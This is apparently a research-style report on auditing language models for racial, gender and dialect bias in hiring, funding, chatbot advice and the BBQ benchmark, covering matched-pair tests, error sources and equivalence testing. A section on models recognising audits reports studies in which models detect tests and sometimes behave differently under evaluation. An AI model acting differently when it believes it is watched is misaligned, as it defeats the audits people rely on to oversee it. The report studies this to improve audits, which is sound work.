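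The GPT-3.5 gap is the same size in percentage points as the one Kline and colleagues found among human employers, but its practical effect differs. The employers contacted about a quarter of applicants, so a gap of 2.1 points reduced Black applicants' contacts by roughly 8%. GPT-3.5 accepted nearly everyone, so the gap reduced Black applicants' acceptances by only about 2%, but made them about a quarter more likely to be rejected. The largest gap in the table, for gender in Claude 3 Haiku, is the only one in either test that implies an impact ratio below 0.8.

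The evidence for a reversal across generations is weaker than the table suggests, because GPT-3.5 is the only model from before 2024. The audits by Gaebler and colleagues and by An and colleagues both found that GPT-3.5 favoured *women*, and the first also found that it favoured minority applicants. OpenAI released several versions of GPT-3.5, and the three audits used different tasks, so either could explain the disagreement. Results also vary within a generation. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest race gap of the fourteen models, while Llama 3.3 70B, released four months later, had no significant race gap. Most of the newer models in this experiment slightly favoured Black and female names, but we can't conclude that older models generally did the opposite. The leading models as of December 2026 came out too late to be included in the experiment.

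### Favoured for the job, offered less pay

The direction of the bias can also depend on what the auditor asks. Gerszberg and colleagues gave 120 résumés to seven older models. Overall, the models were 14% more likely to hire women than men with the same résumé, yet most recommended paying women less. The pay gap averaged under three cents on the dollar across industries.

The salary experiment by Keita and colleagues had similar results. All five models gave male versions the higher average estimate, whether in the role of an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert with fairness training. Differences between the six racial or ethnic groups were less consistent.

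In their smaller test, which used 300 résumés and kept the descriptive wording fixed, a male name, title and pronouns raised DeepSeek's estimate in the recruiter role by $1,208, or about 1.5%. But in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, a DeepSeek model was 2.1 points more likely to advance a woman than a man. An auditor who tested only one of these decisions would reach the wrong conclusion about the other.

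### What a name tells the reader

The method assumes that a name changes only the applicant's apparent race or gender. Names can also suggest social class, education or citizenship, so a model might penalise "Lakisha" because it associates the name with poverty. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked whether employers were reacting to class, using mothers' education from birth certificates, and found little relationship between a name's social background and its callback rate. They also found that an address in a wealthier neighbourhood helped Black-named applicants no more than White-named ones. If employers were reacting to class, one might expect it to help Black-named applicants more.

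That is fairly good evidence about employers in two cities, but it does not show how an LLM interprets the same names. Even if a model reacted to the class a name suggests, penalizing names common among Black applicants would still harm them, so the explanation would matter more for fixing the model than for deciding whether there is a problem. The audit also cannot show how a model treats the many Black applicants whose names are not distinctively Black.

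A name can also fail to signal the intended group. Bertrand and Mullainathan dropped Maurice and Jerome because people did not recognise them as Black names, although birth records showed that they were. When Gaebler and colleagues asked models to identify applicants' race and gender, the answers usually matched the intended group more than 90% of the time. Keita and colleagues ran a similar check on full profiles, which also listed affiliations and sometimes a language. Four models identified Black, Hispanic, Asian and Arab applicants almost perfectly, but identified White applicants only 8% of the time, mostly because the models answered that they could not tell. A "White" résumé may therefore work more like one with no racial cue, and a race gap may partly measure the effect of including any racial cue.

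The choice of names also adds uncertainty that more résumés cannot remove. Suppose an audit uses 20 names per group, and the effects of individual names vary around their group's average with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The difference between the groups then has a standard error of 2 × √(2/20) = 0.63 points, even with millions of résumés. GPT-4o-mini's race gap of 0.61 points could then easily come from the choice of names. The confidence intervals in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* account for using each job posting several times, but not for the choice of names. Using more names reduces this uncertainty, and Keita and colleagues used at least 670 full names per group.

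### Invented résumés and real pools

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* used short, structured applicant profiles and described each job only by its title, company, location and posting date. An and colleagues also warn that their standardised résumés were simpler and more alike than real ones. Added detail can change the results a great deal, since Karvonen and Marks produced race gaps just by adding a company description. A model may also recognise a bare profile as a test.

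An employer can avoid much of this problem by using its own past applications, as Gaebler and colleagues did with the district's. Changing the name alone is not enough, because an application may mention a husband, a women's college or the applicant's ethnic background. Gaebler and colleagues removed such details and listed one of three large Texas universities on every application. These changes make the pairs consistent but remove some information that real applications contain.

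Matched-pair audits also assume that a gap between paired applications will appear when applicants compete for places. As with any gap in scores, the effect on selection grows as the cutoff rises. If scores are normally distributed and a name lowers them by a tenth of a standard deviation, the impact ratio is 0.92 when 50% of the favoured group pass, 0.84 when 10% pass and 0.76 when 1% pass. A name effect that looks harmless in a phone screen can therefore matter much more when a model picks a shortlist from thousands of applications.

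The result can change again when the model compares candidates side by side. *Fragile preferences* found that the order of two résumés affected the choice far more than the candidates' gender did. The auditor should therefore put the renamed applications back into a real applicant pool, run the employer's ranking procedure, and count how often the name changes who makes the shortlist.

In Kline and colleagues' experiment, a Black applicant could do better by applying to less biased companies. If many employers shared one model, that applicant could face the same name penalty at each of them, much like the repeated rejections in the pymetrics records.

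### Group information beyond the name

Tan and colleagues put deliberately strong clues to ethnicity and gender into their nameless résumés, but real applications also contain clues. Gaebler and colleagues could partly predict applicants' race and gender with a simple statistical model, even from text without names, pronouns and colleges. Hiding these details from GPT-3.5 made little difference to the real applicants' impact ratios. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* cites evidence that human employers may also infer gender from other signals in a résumé.

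Gaebler and colleagues therefore call the matched-pair audit a "typically" conservative measure of disparate impact. The word "typically" matters because a name effect can exist even when selection rates are equal, as in the earlier example where group 2 had better résumés.

Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, tried to measure the other routes as well. Most audits give every group identical qualifications, but they used US population data to create 60,884 résumés in which education, experience, names and home states vary with race, gender and age roughly as they do among real workers. They then divided the effect of group membership on a model's score into three parts:

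total effect = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through proxies

Qualifications here are education and years of experience, and proxies are the name and state. For example, if men score three points higher because of longer experience but three points lower through a direct effect, the two cancel out, and comparing average scores would reveal neither effect. Yu and colleagues found this kind of cancellation in 6 of 120 tests, which covered different models, occupations and résumé formats. In 53 tests, qualifications and proxies both had a significant effect.

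The division is not clear-cut. Yu and colleagues found a direct effect in 49 of the 80 tests without a photo, although nothing in the résumé stated the applicant's race or gender. They suggest that the models inferred the group from details such as names and acted on it. But a model can respond only to its input, so this effect must also have passed through the text. It probably appears as "direct" partly because the analysis sorted details with many possible values into broad categories and could miss differences within them. The first names also vary only with gender and age, so the surname is the only part of the name that signals race, and it does so less strongly than a first name like "Lakisha".

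Yu and colleagues say that business necessity could justify the qualifications route, but accept that other classifications are possible. An employer would still have to show that the job requires the education and experience in question.

An employer with real applicants can use both matched pairs and impact ratios. If changing names has no effect but the impact ratio is low, the auditor can use matched pairs to look for the cause. For the screener that rejects people with career gaps, the auditor would fill in the gaps on the rejected applications, submit them again, and count how many more people from each group pass.

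## How reliable a fairness audit is

Two auditors can run matched-pair tests on the same model and report different gaps because they worded the prompt differently, chose different names or ran the test in different months. An audit's margin of error should cover the variation from these choices, but published margins often leave some of it out. For example, the intervals in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* did not account for the choice of names.

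### Splitting the error among its sources

*Generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, estimates how much each feature of a measurement adds to the variation in its results. Older test theory combined all this variation into a single error term. In a hiring audit, the features (or *facets*) include the prompt wording, résumé, name, answer format, list order and model version. The remaining variation comes from chance, including randomness in the model's answers.

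Suppose an auditor measures the gap between two groups' ratings. The true gap varies across reasonable prompt wordings with a standard deviation of 0.10 points, and the difference within a single pair of applications varies with a standard deviation of 1 point. With *w* wordings and *n* pairs in total, the standard error of the average gap is

√(0.10²/*w* + 1²/*n*)

| Wordings | Pairs in total | Error from wording | Error from pairs | Standard error |
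|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.032 | 0.105 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.100 | 0.003 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 0.032 | 0.003 | 0.032 |

With one wording, the standard error never falls below 0.10, however many requests the auditor sends. Ten wordings and 1,000 pairs give a more precise result than one wording and 100,000 pairs. An auditor who used only one wording would not notice the problem, because the standard error calculated from the pairs alone would be 0.003. Names, résumés and other facets add similar terms to the formula.

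Whether a facet counts as error depends on the conclusion the auditor wants to draw. If an employer always uses the same prompt, the auditor needs to test only that prompt. If recruiters write their own prompts, or the auditor wants to describe the model in general, differences in results between prompt wordings are part of the error.

Repeating one prompt measures only the randomness in the model's answers (*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, 2026). In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) simulated ratings of written English. Repeated runs of the same prompt and model had a typical reliability of 0.93 out of 1, but reliability was only 0.74 once differences between prompts and models counted as error. Running one prompt five times raised it to 0.78, while four requests spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88. None of these figures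 revealed that the simulated models favoured long answers. Kishore chose how much variation came from each source, so the numbers illustrate the method and do not describe real models.

*BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) reports how eight models responded to 200 stereotypes. When the researchers asked about a stereotype in three equivalent wordings, the model's answer changed in 10.5% of cases. When they repeated one wording three times, it changed in 6.3% of cases, so chance could explain more than half of the apparent wording effect.

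They then compared ways of spending 200 requests per model. When all the requests used a single prompt template, the bias score differed from the score across all 360 templates by an average of 10.6 percentage points. Spreading the requests at random over the templates reduced the error to 1.9 points. The templates included different tasks, such as completing a sentence or answering as a military expert, so the single-template error reflects much more than differences in wording.

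### Whether the answer format can reverse a bias

Audits disagree about whether models favour or penalise minority applicants. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) proposed that the question's format was one reason. Lukk gave 14 models 600 appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education, with names that signalled race and gender. When the models rated one appeal at a time from 1 to 5, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White claimants and Asian claimants scored 0.05 higher. When the models ranked appeals side by side, Black claimants placed about the same as White claimants and Asian claimants placed 0.067 positions lower. Only the result for Asian claimants clearly changed direction, and the intervals for both of those estimates came close to zero.

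In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They combined 12 profiles in each domain with 40 names. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated the applications, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked applicants in groups of four. The study took 40,726 requests.

None of the 36 planned contrasts, which covered three domains, three formats and four group comparisons, was significant after correction for multiple testing. The main test compared the gap between Black and White applicants in hiring under rating and ranking. The gap changed by an estimated 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.17.

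To check whether their method could find a bias, Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings. The analysis estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 at 0.48 and one of 0.25 at 0.19. It could not distinguish disparities of 0.10 and 0.05 from zero, and the disputed effects are about that size. This check therefore shows that the study would have caught a large bias, but it cannot settle the disagreement with Lukk.

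### Why finding no difference is not evidence of fairness

An audit can fail to find a difference because the model is fair or because the audit was too small. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes this point about claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. Suppose three auditors have agreed that a gap of up to two percentage points in selection rates is tolerable:

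| Audit | Gap | Standard error | Significantly different from zero? | 90% interval | Within two points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 2.0 | No | −2.3 to 4.3 | Unclear |
| B | 1.0 | 0.3 | Yes | 0.5 to 1.5 | Yes |
| C | 4.0 | 0.5 | Yes | 3.2 to 4.8 | No |

A significance test would clear the model in audit A, the least informative audit, and flag the model in audit B, whose gap is almost certainly tolerable. An *equivalence test* starts from the opposite assumption, that the gap is at least as large as the tolerable margin. The model passes only if the whole 90% interval lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% because the test combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) recommends this approach for compliance audits because the firm then has to demonstrate fairness, and because a larger sample helps a fair model pass.

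An auditor should also report the *detection limit*, the smallest true gap that the audit would probably find. If "probably" means an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the limit is 2.8 times the standard error. Audit A's limit is 5.6 points.

Vohra and Ravikiran used the effects Lukk had published as their margins. For ratings in hiring, Black applicants scored 0.047 points higher than White applicants, and the data ruled out a gap above 0.084, just inside the margin of 0.090. For rankings, the first sample could rule out only gaps above 0.174 positions, well above the margin of 0.067. After the researchers added 12,000 ranked applications, the bound fell to 0.052. They disclose that they decided to collect the extra data after seeing the first result. In lending and triage, the detection limits for rankings were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so the audit could have missed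 a penalty as large as the one Lukk reported.

These margins are the sizes of earlier findings, so a gap within them is not necessarily harmless. Passing the test means the hiring gap is smaller than Lukk's, but the ratings are still consistent with a small advantage for Black applicants. The extended ranking test also compared Black and White applicants, while the penalty Lukk found was for Asian claimants. Vohra and Ravikiran let models rank applicants equally, which the earlier side-by-side audits did not. On Lukk's own appeals, their five models produced gaps in the same directions as Lukk's, but both intervals included zero. The study is good evidence against a reversal as large as the published one for Black applicants in hiring, but much weaker evidence about other groups and domains.

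### Effects that the auditor creates

List order mattered about as much as any demographic cue in the same study. Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest group difference. The estimates are too uncertain to show which effect is larger. An auditor can cancel the order effect by placing each group in each position equally often. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026), a later audit protocol, also swaps the order of the options.

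Forcing a model to choose between résumés can make it look much more biased. For *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote 620 résumés for jobs in Sydney, varying only a section on activities and interests that suggested an applicant's background. When nine open models had to pick one résumé from each pair, they overwhelmingly chose the first. One comparison with Anglo applicants gave a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, which would count as severe adverse impact under the four-fifths rule. The disparity disappeared when the researchers allowed ties, because seven of the nine models then called at least 94% of pairs equal. When the models scored résumés separately, any common effect of background was below 0.13 points out of 100.

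Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 ratio spurious. It would still matter to an employer that makes the model choose between equal candidates, because one of them has to lose. Allowing ties can also hide a slight preference. The auditor should therefore use the employer's answer format. Comparisons between models can also depend on the format. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested three small models and found that their ranking on gender bias often reversed between formats.

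Vohra and Ravikiran found a different kind of error in their own data. Their schedule had accidentally given Black names to weaker applications. After they reworded the rating instructions, applications with Black names averaged 3.01 and those with White names 3.43, an apparent penalty of 0.42 points. The gap had been almost the same under the original wording, when the applications assigned Black names averaged 2.96 and those assigned White names 3.39. When they compared the same applications under both wordings, the rewording had almost no effect on the racial gap.

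### The same model a year later

An audit can also go out of date. New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit for up to a year, and Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested whether results last that long. In September 2025, Facchini asked four models how much to invest in a start-up, changing only the founder's name and university. A year later, only GPT-4.1 was still available under the same identifier and through the same service.

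Facchini sent GPT-4.1 the same prompts again. The advantage for founders from elite universities had fallen from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and the advantage for French names over White American ones from 0.30 to zero. Both changes were statistically significant if each of the 5,400 requests per year is treated as independent, but neither was when Facchini used the 36 founder names as the units of analysis. Tested together, however, the audit's nine effects had changed significantly (*p* = 0.005).

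Facchini could not tell whether the change came from the model or from the way OpenAI runs it. Some results changed faster, such as Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite universities, which rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in five weeks. Like Roy and colleagues, Facchini recommends a new audit whenever the model changes, but an employer may not know about a change unless the provider announces it.

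### When a model recognises the audit

Models can often detect that they are being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use. Given one of each, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time. Each company's newest model did better than its older ones.

Vohra and Ravikiran showed models their earlier requests and asked what each was for. When applications in a ranking differed only in name, the models always chose "a test of fairness or demographic bias" from a list of options, and they gave a similar answer in their own words 89% of the time. When the applicants also differed in quality, which disguised the comparison, the rates fell to 70% and 2%. The 70% doesn't show that the models recognized the test, because they also chose the fairness option for 74% of rankings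 with no demographic comparison. For single applications, no model suggested on its own that the request was a fairness test. An auditor can therefore make a matched-pair test less obvious by sending each version separately.

Recognising a test does not necessarily change a model's behaviour. In Lukk's experiment, models also divided $10,000 among claimants. The typical model gave everyone the same amount every time when the appeals differed only in a name that signalled race, but only 2% of the time when the appeals also described different situations. The average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. Part of that rise may be noise, because Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of which race received more, and chance makes such an average larger when the amounts vary more.

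Lukk considers three explanations for the equal splits: the models recognised the audit, the prompts resembled bias tests in their training data, or equal treatment was the right answer. Lukk thinks the behaviour is specific to race and gender because models rarely split the money equally between claimants with different causes of need. But the cause of someone's need may be a reason to give them more. Vohra and Ravikiran made a better comparison, between applicants who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. Their models ranked those applicants equally every time, as they did when only race differed. Identical qualifications are enough to explain these ties, though the models also usually described the hobby comparisons as fairness tests.

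Other evidence is mixed. In *Value Leakage* (2026), telling models that a prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced a bias unrelated to demographic groups. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which the compliance rate changed by more than 1% in only five of 25 models, and another in which models that mentioned being tested behaved much as usual. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) found that test-like prompts made six older open models use "they" more and "he" less. Gao and Kreiss compare this to how people in psychology experiments respond to what the researcher seems to expect, but do not claim that the models have a separate internal "testing mode".

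Job applicants also present themselves differently when someone is assessing them. *Individual Difference Variables and the Occurrence and Effectiveness of Faking Behavior* cites a study in which over 90% of participants admitted lying at least once in an interview. On personality questionnaires, faking raises average scores and narrows their spread. *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories* reports that faking also makes the scores less valid, but Geiger, Olderbak and colleagues (2018) cite pooled evidence in *The “g” in Faking* that it does not. They suggest that faking well takes cognitive ability, which would also help in many jobs.

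That defence does not work for a model, because skill at spotting tests is not evidence that it treats applicants fairly. A model may also answer carefully only because the prompt resembles its training data, whereas an applicant does so to get the job. Employers can rarely assess applicants without their knowledge, but auditors can make a test look like ordinary work by putting copies of real applications, with the names changed, through the employer's system one at a time.

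### How many requests an audit needs

To have an 80% chance of showing that a model with no true gap is within two percentage points of equality, an auditor needs a standard error of about 0.68 points. If changing the name changes the decision in 12% of pairs, as it did for GPT-oss-120b, that requires about 2,600 pairs. A margin of one point would require four times as many pairs.

Now suppose the gap also varies across wordings, with a standard deviation of one point. An audit with one wording would pass the fair model only about 28% of the time, even with unlimited pairs. With five wordings, about 4,500 pairs would be enough for the original 80% chance.

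Choosing queries selectively can reduce the number an audit needs. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) train two small models to imitate the audited one. Both fit the answers collected so far, but one has the largest possible group gap and the other the smallest. The auditor then queries the cases on which the two models' answers differ most. This method took 144 queries to estimate a gap in a toxic-comment classifier's accuracy to within 0.02, compared with 5,956 for ordinary stratified sampling, but the researchers had deliberately made that classifier very biased. The reduction was smaller for a commercial model that identified occupations from biographies, from 1,748 queries to 340. The method also needs cases with known correct answers, which hiring audits often lack.

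Auditors can also share the work. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, simulated 20 auditors with different collections of online comments. When the collections differed greatly, many auditors found a gap in the wrong direction. Adding up their counts gives the correct gap for all the comments together, which averaging their gaps would not do. Two dishonest auditors could still make an unfair model look fair by submitting false counts, so the researchers give less weight to auditors whose reports are inconsistent over time. Adding up counts across jobs in a hiring audit has the same drawback as pooling the pymetrics data.

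### The minimum an audit report should state

- The model identifier, the dates of testing, the full prompts and settings, the answer format and whether the model could declare a tie.
- The number of wordings, names, résumés and list orders, how much the gap varied across each, and which of these the employer keeps fixed.
- The gap and its interval, calculated so that repeated requests about the same name or résumé do not count as independent evidence.
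- The largest tolerable gap, why the auditor chose it before testing, the result of the equivalence test and the detection limit.
- Whether the audit recovered a planted disparity of about that size, and whether every group received equally strong applications.
- Whether the model saw applications separately or side by side, and any evidence that it recognised the test.
- Which changes to the model, prompt or hiring process would require a new audit.

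## Assistants and open-ended text: auditing where nobody is selected

Suppose two users send a chatbot the same message: "I've been a nursing assistant for six years and I'm good at maths. What should I do next?" The chatbot has stored one user's name as Ashley and the other's as Brian. It suggests a nursing degree to Ashley and a course in health data analysis to Brian. Both suggestions are sensible, and the chatbot has rejected nobody. Most of what an auditor would use to judge a hiring test is missing:

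| Missing element | In the example | Measures that become undefined |
|---|---|---|
| A decision | The chatbot advises both users and selects neither | Selection rate, impact ratio, positive predictive value |
| A criterion | Nobody knows which career would suit either user better | True and false positive rates, calibration, Cleary's regression |
| A cutoff | The answer is text, with no score to compare with a threshold | Einhorn and Bass's rule |
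| A fixed set of questions | The next user will ask something else | Differential item functioning |
| A known group | Many users never give a name, race or sex | Every comparison between groups |

An auditor can create a decision artificially, for example by counting how often the chatbot recommends a degree to women and to men. But the auditor then chooses which feature of the answer to count, and still has no criterion for judging whether a gap is an error. The matched-pair method transfers better because it needs only two answers to the same message and a way to judge the difference between them.

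### Changing the user's name

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI used this method on six of the company's models. They distinguish "first-person" fairness towards a chatbot's users from "third-person" fairness towards the people a system ranks. They took 1.1 million opening messages that ChatGPT's paying users had sent in late 2023 and early 2024, and generated new answers as if the user had a different name. They replayed only the opening messages because a different answer might have changed what the user wrote next.

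GPT-4o compared the answers two at a time, without being told which user had received which, and judged whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would represent a harmful stereotype. The score is the rate of pairs that fit the stereotype minus the rate of pairs that reverse it. Suppose the chatbot suggests the nursing degree to 60% of women and 40% of men, and data analysis to everyone else. A random pair then has a 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% chance of fitting the stereotype and a 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% chance of reversing it. The score is 20%, the same as the gap between the two groups' rates. If the chatbot ignored names and made each suggestion half the time, the score would be zero, but a quarter of the pairs would still fit the stereotype, so a single pair like Ashley's and Brian's doesn't prove that names affected the answers.

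Across random chats, the net score for gender was below 0.1% for every model. It was highest for open-ended tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2% when writing stories, while the other models stayed below 1% on all 66 tasks examined. These rates are small but not negligible for a widely used product. If the true rate were 0.05%, 100 million requests from women would produce about 50,000 more stereotyped answers than the same requests from men. Eloundou and colleagues found no significant differences between groups in accuracy, clarity or other aspects of quality.

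All of these figures depend on GPT-4o's ratings, which correlated 0.86 with people's for gender, 0.75 for comparisons of Asian and White names, 0.67 for Black and White names and 0.34 for Hispanic and White names. The low rates of racial stereotyping are therefore less reliable than those for gender, since an inconsistent rater can miss real differences. In an early version, the researchers told GPT-4o which user had received which answer, and it rated nearly every difference harmful. It often still did so after they swapped the users. Hiding the group from the rater, as in a well-run essay exam, reduced the problem.

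OpenAI still uses a version of this test. Its system card for GPT-5.6, from July 2026, describes more than 600 conversations in which a user gives a typically male or female name and then makes a request, such as asking for a fairytale. GPT-4o is still the rater, which helps keep scores comparable over time. OpenAI chose requests that had produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o mini, an older model, and divides the result by ten to estimate bias in ordinary use.

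Both choices make the result harder to interpret. A new model will tend to look better than GPT-4o mini on requests picked for GPT-4o mini's failures, even if it has as many failures elsewhere. Dividing by ten is accurate only if the new model's bias on hard requests exceeds its ordinary bias by about the same factor as the older model's did.

### Reactions to dialect and writing style

A name test keeps the message fixed, so it cannot detect whether an assistant responds differently to different ways of writing. This is a large gap because every chat contains the user's own words, but ChatGPT had access to the user's name in only about 15% of chats when Eloundou and colleagues wrote their paper.

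In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted the matched guise, a method from linguistics in which listeners judge speakers of two dialects. They tested 12 versions of five models, the newest being GPT-4, on tweets in African American English and in standard American English. One set contained 2,019 tweets and translations into the other dialect with the same meaning. The models completed sentences such as "a person who says this tends to be", and the prompts never mentioned race.

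The models associated African American English with words such as "lazy" and "ignorant", and matched its speakers to less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. Among defendants guilty of murder, they sentenced to death 27.7% of those who used African American English and 22.8% of those who used standard English.

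Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. They measured how favourable each model's strongest associations were, from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive):

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about African Americans by name | −0.22 | +1.05 |
| Shown African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The extra training greatly improved what the model associated with the group's name but did not significantly change its reaction to the dialect. An auditor who tested only explicit mentions of race would have concluded that the problem was solved, but reducing one kind of bias does not guarantee a reduction in another. Eloundou and colleagues, by contrast, found that reinforcement learning, a similar stage of training, reduced gender stereotyping based on names by a factor of roughly 3 to 12.

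The trials are unrealistic, because no court decides a case on one tweet. Forcing a model to choose can also exaggerate a slight preference, as Chen and Xiao found with résumés. Even so, the translated tweets are strong evidence that the dialect itself caused the difference. Hofmann and colleagues found that neither a bias against all dialects nor one against all departures from standard English adequately explained the results.

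*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found dialect bias in newer models too, including Llama 3.1 8B, and reported that naming the dialect in the prompt made the bias larger. The apparent conflict with the earlier result may come from the prompts. Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans as a group, while the later experiment labelled the dialect of a particular tweet. Developers may have trained models to speak well of the group without changing how the models judge its dialect. The later researchers also retrained Llama to give both the dialect and standard English versions of a tweet the score it had originally given the standard version, which reduced the bias on traits such as intelligence and politeness.

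Reward models, which score possible answers while a developer trains an assistant, may be part of the cause. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) found that reward models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately for African American Language than for mainstream White English. The models also steered conversations towards mainstream English, even when the user had written in African American Language.

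Writing style can affect the substance of an answer too. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) tested Llama 3 and Qwen3 on subjects including medical advice, eligibility for government benefits and politically charged facts. On some subjects, the models gave Black and White users, or women and men, different answers to more than half of the questions. That figure counts differences in any direction, so we can't tell from it which group got better answers.

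### Worse help, stereotypes and tailoring

A difference between answers can mean that one group gets worse help, that the content is stereotyped, or that the assistant has adapted to something relevant about the user. An auditor needs different evidence for each of these.

For tasks with right answers, an auditor can detect worse help by comparing error rates across groups of users, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues did with factual questions. Tone has no right answer, but the people who receive the replies can judge it. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment with ten varieties of English, in which native speakers rated replies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They found the replies to minority varieties, such as Nigerian English, more stereotyping and condescending than those to standard varieties.

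Stereotyped content can be as accurate and polite as any other. A user named Ashley may get excellent advice about nursing degrees. The harm comes when an assistant suggests nursing to thousands of women and data analysis to equally qualified men. No individual user can see that pattern, and an audit of answer quality would miss it.

Tailoring an answer to a user is legitimate when the information about the user bears on the request. Age matters for medical advice and some government benefits, so a different answer may be correct, but it should not matter for a factual question about politics. Names are a harder case. Eloundou and colleagues point out that names do not reliably reveal anyone's race or gender, which is a reason to ignore them, but that adapting to a likely preference might help more users than it annoys. One of the few notable racial differences they found was in restaurant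 suggestions, where a model might suggest an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name.

An auditor can test the tailoring explanation by supplying the missing information. Suppose Ashley and Brian both add that they want the best-paid job they can get and have no family commitments. If the chatbot still recommends different careers, it is not responding to a difference in their stated needs. If the recommendations now match, the chatbot had been assuming their needs based on gender instead of asking, much as the models in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* inferred work preferences from demographic cues.

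Long conversations make the distinction harder to draw. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), a study of AI companions, found that GPT-4.1 agreed with women's stated beliefs more than with men's. It also asked fewer follow-up questions when users at high psychological risk described distressing events. Asking fewer questions might be gentler on someone in distress, but it could also mean that the people who most need help get less of it. On the companion services Character.AI and Replika, the topic of conversation affected responses more than who the user was. An auditor who compares groups without accounting for topic could therefore mistake its effect for a difference in how the groups are treated.

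### How BBQ scores a model

Many developers also report a score on a bias benchmark, which avoids these complications by asking every model the same questions. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) has 58,492 questions, each offering a stereotyped answer, an answer that goes against the stereotype, and "unknown". *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* describes BBQ's main measure as the share of stereotyped answers among answers other than "unknown".

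 That 2025 study uses the benchmark's original bias scores. For questions that leave out the deciding fact, where "unknown" is correct, the score is

(1 − accuracy) × (2 × share of stereotyped answers − 1)

Every wrong answer to these questions names someone, so the formula simplifies to the number of stereotyped answers minus the number of answers against the stereotype, divided by the number of questions. The gap in a matched-pair audit has the same form. Multiplying by 100 gives a scale from −100 to 100. Two invented models show what the score leaves out:

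| Answers to 1,000 questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" (correct) | 900 | 400 |
| Stereotyped | 80 | 330 |
| Against the stereotype | 20 | 270 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 40% |
| Bias score | 6 | 6 |

Model B's answers accuse someone without evidence six times as often as model A's, but those accusations are more evenly spread, so the two models get the same bias score. A model that answered at random would score about zero. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) warns of such "vacuous neutrality" in small models. Developers should always report accuracy next to the bias score.

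Anthropic's system cards from May and June 2026, like the September one, have a section on BBQ. Because the benchmark is saturated, a good result mainly rules out a crude failure and gives little basis for choosing between two current models.

### Whether benchmark scores predict bias in use

A benchmark is a test, so its developer has to defend the claim that it measures "bias", just as an employer has to defend a test of "leadership". *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2020 review by Su Lin Blodgett and others, which found that research papers often defined "bias" vaguely and used the word for many different problems. These problems included stereotyping, unequal allocation of jobs or money, and systems that work less well for some groups. A model could do well on one of these and badly on another.

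Lum and colleagues tested whether short, artificial "trick tests" predict what models do in more realistic tasks. One measured whom models took the pronoun to refer to in sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because she was overwhelmed with clients". Another measured whether a male or female word was more likely to follow the name of an occupation. For the realistic tasks, seven models wrote bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users and exercises for English learners, all about people in 40 occupations. The researchers applied the same three measures of gender bias to both kinds of task.

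Among the three Llama 2 models, the middle-sized one was the least biased on every trick test. On realistic tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons, fewer than the three expected by chance. Results also differed between the realistic tasks, so a developer could not simply replace the trick tests with one realistic task, such as writing bedtime stories.

This is a serious warning, but the experiment was small. An auditor would need about 29 models for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 between two tests, and Lum and colleagues had seven, all now old. They criticised BBQ because hardly any user would ask a model to guess whether an unnamed girl or boy is better at maths, but they did not run BBQ, so their experiment did not test whether it predicts bias in use.

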